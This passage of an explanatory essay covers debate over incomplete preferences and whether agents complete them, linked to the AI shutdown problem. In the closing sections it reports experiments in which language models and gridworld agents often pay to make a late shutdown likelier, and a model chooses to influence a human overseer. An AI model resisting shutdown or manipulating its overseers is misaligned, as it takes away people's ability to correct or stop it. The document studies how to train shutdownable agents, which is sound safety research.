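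The members must also agree about how likely each offer is, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. The offers must also be possible. If nobody ever offers pepperoni to people with anchovy, John gains nothing from David's promise. One commenter on the post gives the example of irreversible choices, where there is never an offer to trade back.

Contracts may also take resources to make, and bargaining can fail. Another commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an economics result showing that rational traders with private information cannot always avoid inefficient outcomes. This is a serious problem for markets and committees, but it matters less for a single agent, which has no private information to hide from itself.

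### Are the gaps to blame, or the vetoes?

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. The pizza example supports this. Keeping both vetoes gives each member 3.024, while the randomised contract gives each 3.072, so an agent that compared whole plans would never adopt the veto policy. Caprice and DSM both rule out that policy at the start. Thornley adds that Caprice already makes the shift from mushroom to pepperoni that the contract is meant to achieve.

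Thornley adds that a short-sighted agent has no reason to complete its preferences either. If it turns down anchovy without realising that anchovy could have led to pepperoni, it does not know that it missed anything. Agents that look ahead can avoid the loss without completing their preferences. That leaves the case of a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley grants that such a designer might choose complete preferences, but the designer could also leave them incomplete.

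Even a designer may gain nothing by closing a gap. Suppose the agent will choose between law (A) and poetry (B) in one of two situations. In the first, taking poetry leads to an offer of law with a bonus (A+). In the second, taking law leads to an offer of poetry with a bonus (B+). A short-sighted agent misses a better version of its own choice if it takes law in the first situation or poetry in the second. If the situations are equally likely and it takes law with probability p, its chance of missing out is

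½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, always taking poetry lowers the chance to 0.4, but only foresight can lower it to zero.

Wentworth answered that looking ahead is not enough, because an agent in a realistic environment seldom knows which offers will come. Thornley replied that the agent can treat unknown offers as chance events. Suppose it takes poetry, worth (4, 10) on u₁ and u₂, and has an even chance of being offered a swap for A+, worth (11, 5). If it plans to accept the swap, its expected utilities are (7.5, 7.5). Keeping law is worth (10, 4), which is better on u₁ but worse on u₂, so the agent has a preferential gap between the two plans and neither is dominated.

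Wentworth also observed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its preference gaps and closing them. Thornley conceded that this remains a problem, because turning a gap into a strict preference would not make the agent do anything it currently disprefers. He also accepted another commenter's suggestion that Caprice adds preferences as the agent makes choices, though he thought the preferences might take a very long time to become complete, or never do so. By 2023, the defence had shown that an agent can avoid dominated outcomes without closing its gaps, but had not shown that the agent would keep them.

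### Choosing a plan without preferring it

Petersen addresses this second question in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He distinguishes between the options an agent may choose, the options it must choose and the option it actually chooses. He illustrates this with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the water instead.

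The same is true of an agent that gives up law and, under DSM, must then take poetry over lower-paid law (A−). The agent had already ruled out A− at the start, so this choice does not show a new preference. It could have ended up with either law or poetry, and following one acceptable plan does not change which others it could have followed. Petersen and his co-author on this part, Eric Chen, conclude that the agent's preferences do not become complete in practice when it knows its decision tree or has probabilities for the parts it doesn't know.

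That conclusion rests on a conceptual argument, but Petersen also has formal results for an agent that discovers parts of the tree it had never considered. Suppose the agent thinks its only choice is between law and poetry, and takes poetry. It then discovers that it can keep poetry or go back to a choice between the two careers. The discovery adds a new path but no new outcome, and DSM still lets the agent end up with either career. More generally, Petersen's Proposition 7 shows that no completion occurs in any tree without chance events if the outcomes stay fixed.

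New outcomes can change this. Suppose the agent turns down law for poetry and then discovers that it could swap poetry for A−, a lower-paid law career. Accepting would leave it worse off than if it had taken the first law career, so an extended version of DSM requires it to keep poetry. If it had never been offered the better-paid law career, it could have chosen either poetry or A−. Petersen accepts that this is a case of completion.

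### A limit on completion

To limit how far this can go, Petersen sorts all the options into classes. The agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two options from different classes. For example, law, poetry and teaching careers might each form a class, with different salaries within each. However many options the agent discovers, it may still choose the best option from any class when these are all available together, because nothing in that option's class beats it and the agent cannot compare it with anything else. With three classes, the agent may therefore choose any of at least three options.

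The result is more limited than it might seem, because it covers only options that no other option beats. Once the agent has turned down the best-paid law career, the rule may favour poetry over every other law career from then on. Most of the original gaps between law and poetry would then make no difference to its choices.

Petersen's bound also requires that options in different classes never be comparable, and many agents with a utility set don't meet this condition. After seven pay cuts, law is worth (3, −3), and the agent ranks it below both the original law career and poetry, which is worth (4, 10). The low-paid law career is therefore comparable with both, although they are not comparable with each other, so no division into classes fits these preferences and the bound does not apply. The bound does apply when no improvement, however large, would make an option in one class better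 than an option in another.

### Does the agent complete its preferences at the start?

Wentworth objected that it does not matter whether the agent *had* to choose a plan if, from then on, it will behave as though it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, completion still happens under DSM, but all of it moves to the first moment.

A series of pizza choices shows why this objection has force. Suppose John and David choose between mushroom and anchovy on Monday and between anchovy and pepperoni on Tuesday, and each person's total utility is the sum of his utilities for the two evenings.

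| Monday | Tuesday | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | 4 | 3 |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | 3 | 5 |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | 6 | 2 |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | 5 | 4 |

The committee has a gap on each evening. But if it chooses mushroom on Monday, it must choose pepperoni on Tuesday, because mushroom then anchovy is worse for both members than anchovy then pepperoni. Each of the other three plans fits some fixed weighting of the two utility functions. David's weight is at most 1/3 for mushroom then pepperoni, between 1/3 and 2/3 for anchovy then pepperoni, and at least 2/3 for anchovy twice.

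The same holds for a longer series of choices that the agent foresees. If its plans can include coin tosses, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of the agent's utility functions. When utilities add up across separate choices, such a plan also maximizes that same average at each choice. The agent therefore chooses throughout as if it had a single utility function, except that it may break ties in different ways.

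Petersen answered that the plan still does not reveal a preference. An agent that chooses poetry when it could have had law with a bonus might choose law if it faced the same menu again, and anyone who inferred a fixed ranking from its first choice would then predict the second wrongly. He argued that the important fact is which plans the agent finds acceptable beforehand, because an agent that finds several acceptable has no reason to shift probability from one to another.

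Both are partly right. If the agent foresees a long series of choices whose results add up, Wentworth can predict every later choice in it from a single weighting, once he knows which weighting fits the agent's plan. Before the series begins, no single weighting predicts which plan the agent will choose. Whether gaps in the agent's preferences remain in practice therefore depends on whether the choices of interest all belong to one plan.

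### What behaviour can reveal

To detect gaps in an agent's preferences from its behaviour, an experimenter needs separate trials, with the agent starting afresh in each. One sequence of choices is not enough, because any sequence that Caprice permits fits a single utility function.

Suppose that over many separate trials, the agent sometimes chooses A and sometimes B when offered those two, and sometimes A− and sometimes B when offered those two, but always chooses A over A−. As in the small-improvement argument, no single utility function fits all three patterns, even if the agent chooses at random between tied options, because A and A− would both have to tie with B and therefore with each other.

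This test has two weaknesses. An agent with complete preferences might make random mistakes when two options are almost equally good, as the human subjects may have done in the experiments on gaps. The experimenter can check for this by making A− much worse, since mistakes should become rarer as the difference grows. It is harder to rule out an agent that picks one complete ranking at random at the start of each trial and follows it to the end. On Wentworth's account of DSM, an agent with gaps does exactly this. Separate trials can show that no single utility function governs all of an agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent has gaps during a trial.

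### Why the question matters for shutdown

These authors care about completion because of the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can influence the button. Its assumptions include transitivity, backward induction and that the agent does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed to what it expects when someone presses it, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only when it is exactly indifferent.

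Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have gaps between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would still have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it could work well in the time it had. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. He argues that POST, together with other conditions, leads to Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to change how likely it is to shut down earlier or later. Completing the agent's preferences would defeat the proposal, because an agent that came to prefer longer trajectories would again have a reason to resist shutdown. POST does provide the separate classes that Petersen's bound requires, one for each length.

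### Neutrality and the utility set

To be neutral about when it is shut down, an agent needs more than gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but its work would then score only 3 or 8. Spending the time raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score at each shutdown time, so a neutral agent must refuse.

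An agent that follows the unanimity rule does not have to refuse to pay. Suppose one of its utility functions adds 20 points for a long trajectory and another adds 20 for a short one. Under the first function, paying is worth 20.5 and refusing is worth 14. Under the second, paying is worth 12.5 and refusing is worth 18. Because the functions disagree, the agent has a preferential gap between paying and refusing, and maximality permits it to pay.

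A different utility set would not solve the problem. If the agent refuses to alter the chances at any positive cost, however small, continuity requires it to find the original chances at least as good as the altered ones when the cost is zero. By independence, it must then find the short trajectory at least as good as the long one, which POST rules out. The multi-utility theorem therefore cannot represent the preferences over lotteries that Thornley wants.

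### Training for gaps

Experimenters have begun to train agents to satisfy POST. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024; published 2025) used simple agents that moved around a small grid, collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. During training, each agent repeated the same grid many times, and its reward shrank when it kept choosing the same trajectory length. The reward for each coin also depended on how much the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length, so a long trajectory did not earn more just because it offered more coins. The agents learned to vary the length and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose.

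In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that use neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, and agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74 per cent compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary agents.

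In June 2026, a revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, by Thornley, Cullen and colleagues, reported results for two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 2,048 prompts that described a task and offered four options, a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. One test used 500 new prompts of this kind. Another used 500 prompts in which the model could accept a worse result to make a late shutdown more likely, including the example with scores of 4 and 9. Training included no choices between lotteries.

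| Model | Chance of choosing the longer trajectory | Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |

After training, both models almost always chose the better result at whichever length they picked. Training also lowered the chance of paying, and added randomness alone would not explain this for Llama, whose chance moved further from 50 per cent. But both models still had a substantial probability of paying, and Neutrality requires that they never pay. In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, training a smaller Llama model reduced how often it chose to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent.

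Thorstad objects that neutrality about length can lead to large losses. In his example, pressing the button extends a trajectory from two steps to five and lets the agent reach more coins. A neutral agent still takes the short trajectory half the time, however many coins the long one offers. The experimenters acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley expects agents that satisfy Neutrality to be useful in the ordinary sense too, but Cullen and colleagues left that test for later work. If the loss is real, developers will be tempted to reward total performance, which would train the agent to prefer longer trajectories. Like the far-sighted designer in the contracting argument, they would have a motive to close the agent's preferential gap between trajectories of different lengths.

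The experiments provide what evidence separate trials can. In one test, the smaller Llama model responded to 1,000 prompts, each offering a choice between a short trajectory with fewer coins and a long one with more, in varying amounts. It chose the short one 564 times and the long one 436 times, and it never took fewer coins than it could have had at the same length. Ties on a single utility function could not explain this, because a short trajectory with 30 coins cannot tie with both a long one with 40 and a long one with 41.

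None of these tests checks for completion. The language models made one choice per prompt, and none of the tests had an agent turn down an option, discover a new one and then choose again, as in Petersen's examples. The agents also could not commit in advance or change their own preferences. Cullen and colleagues plan to train larger agents in more complex environments. To test for completion there, they would need to measure the same gaps before and after a long task in which the agent passes up many options.
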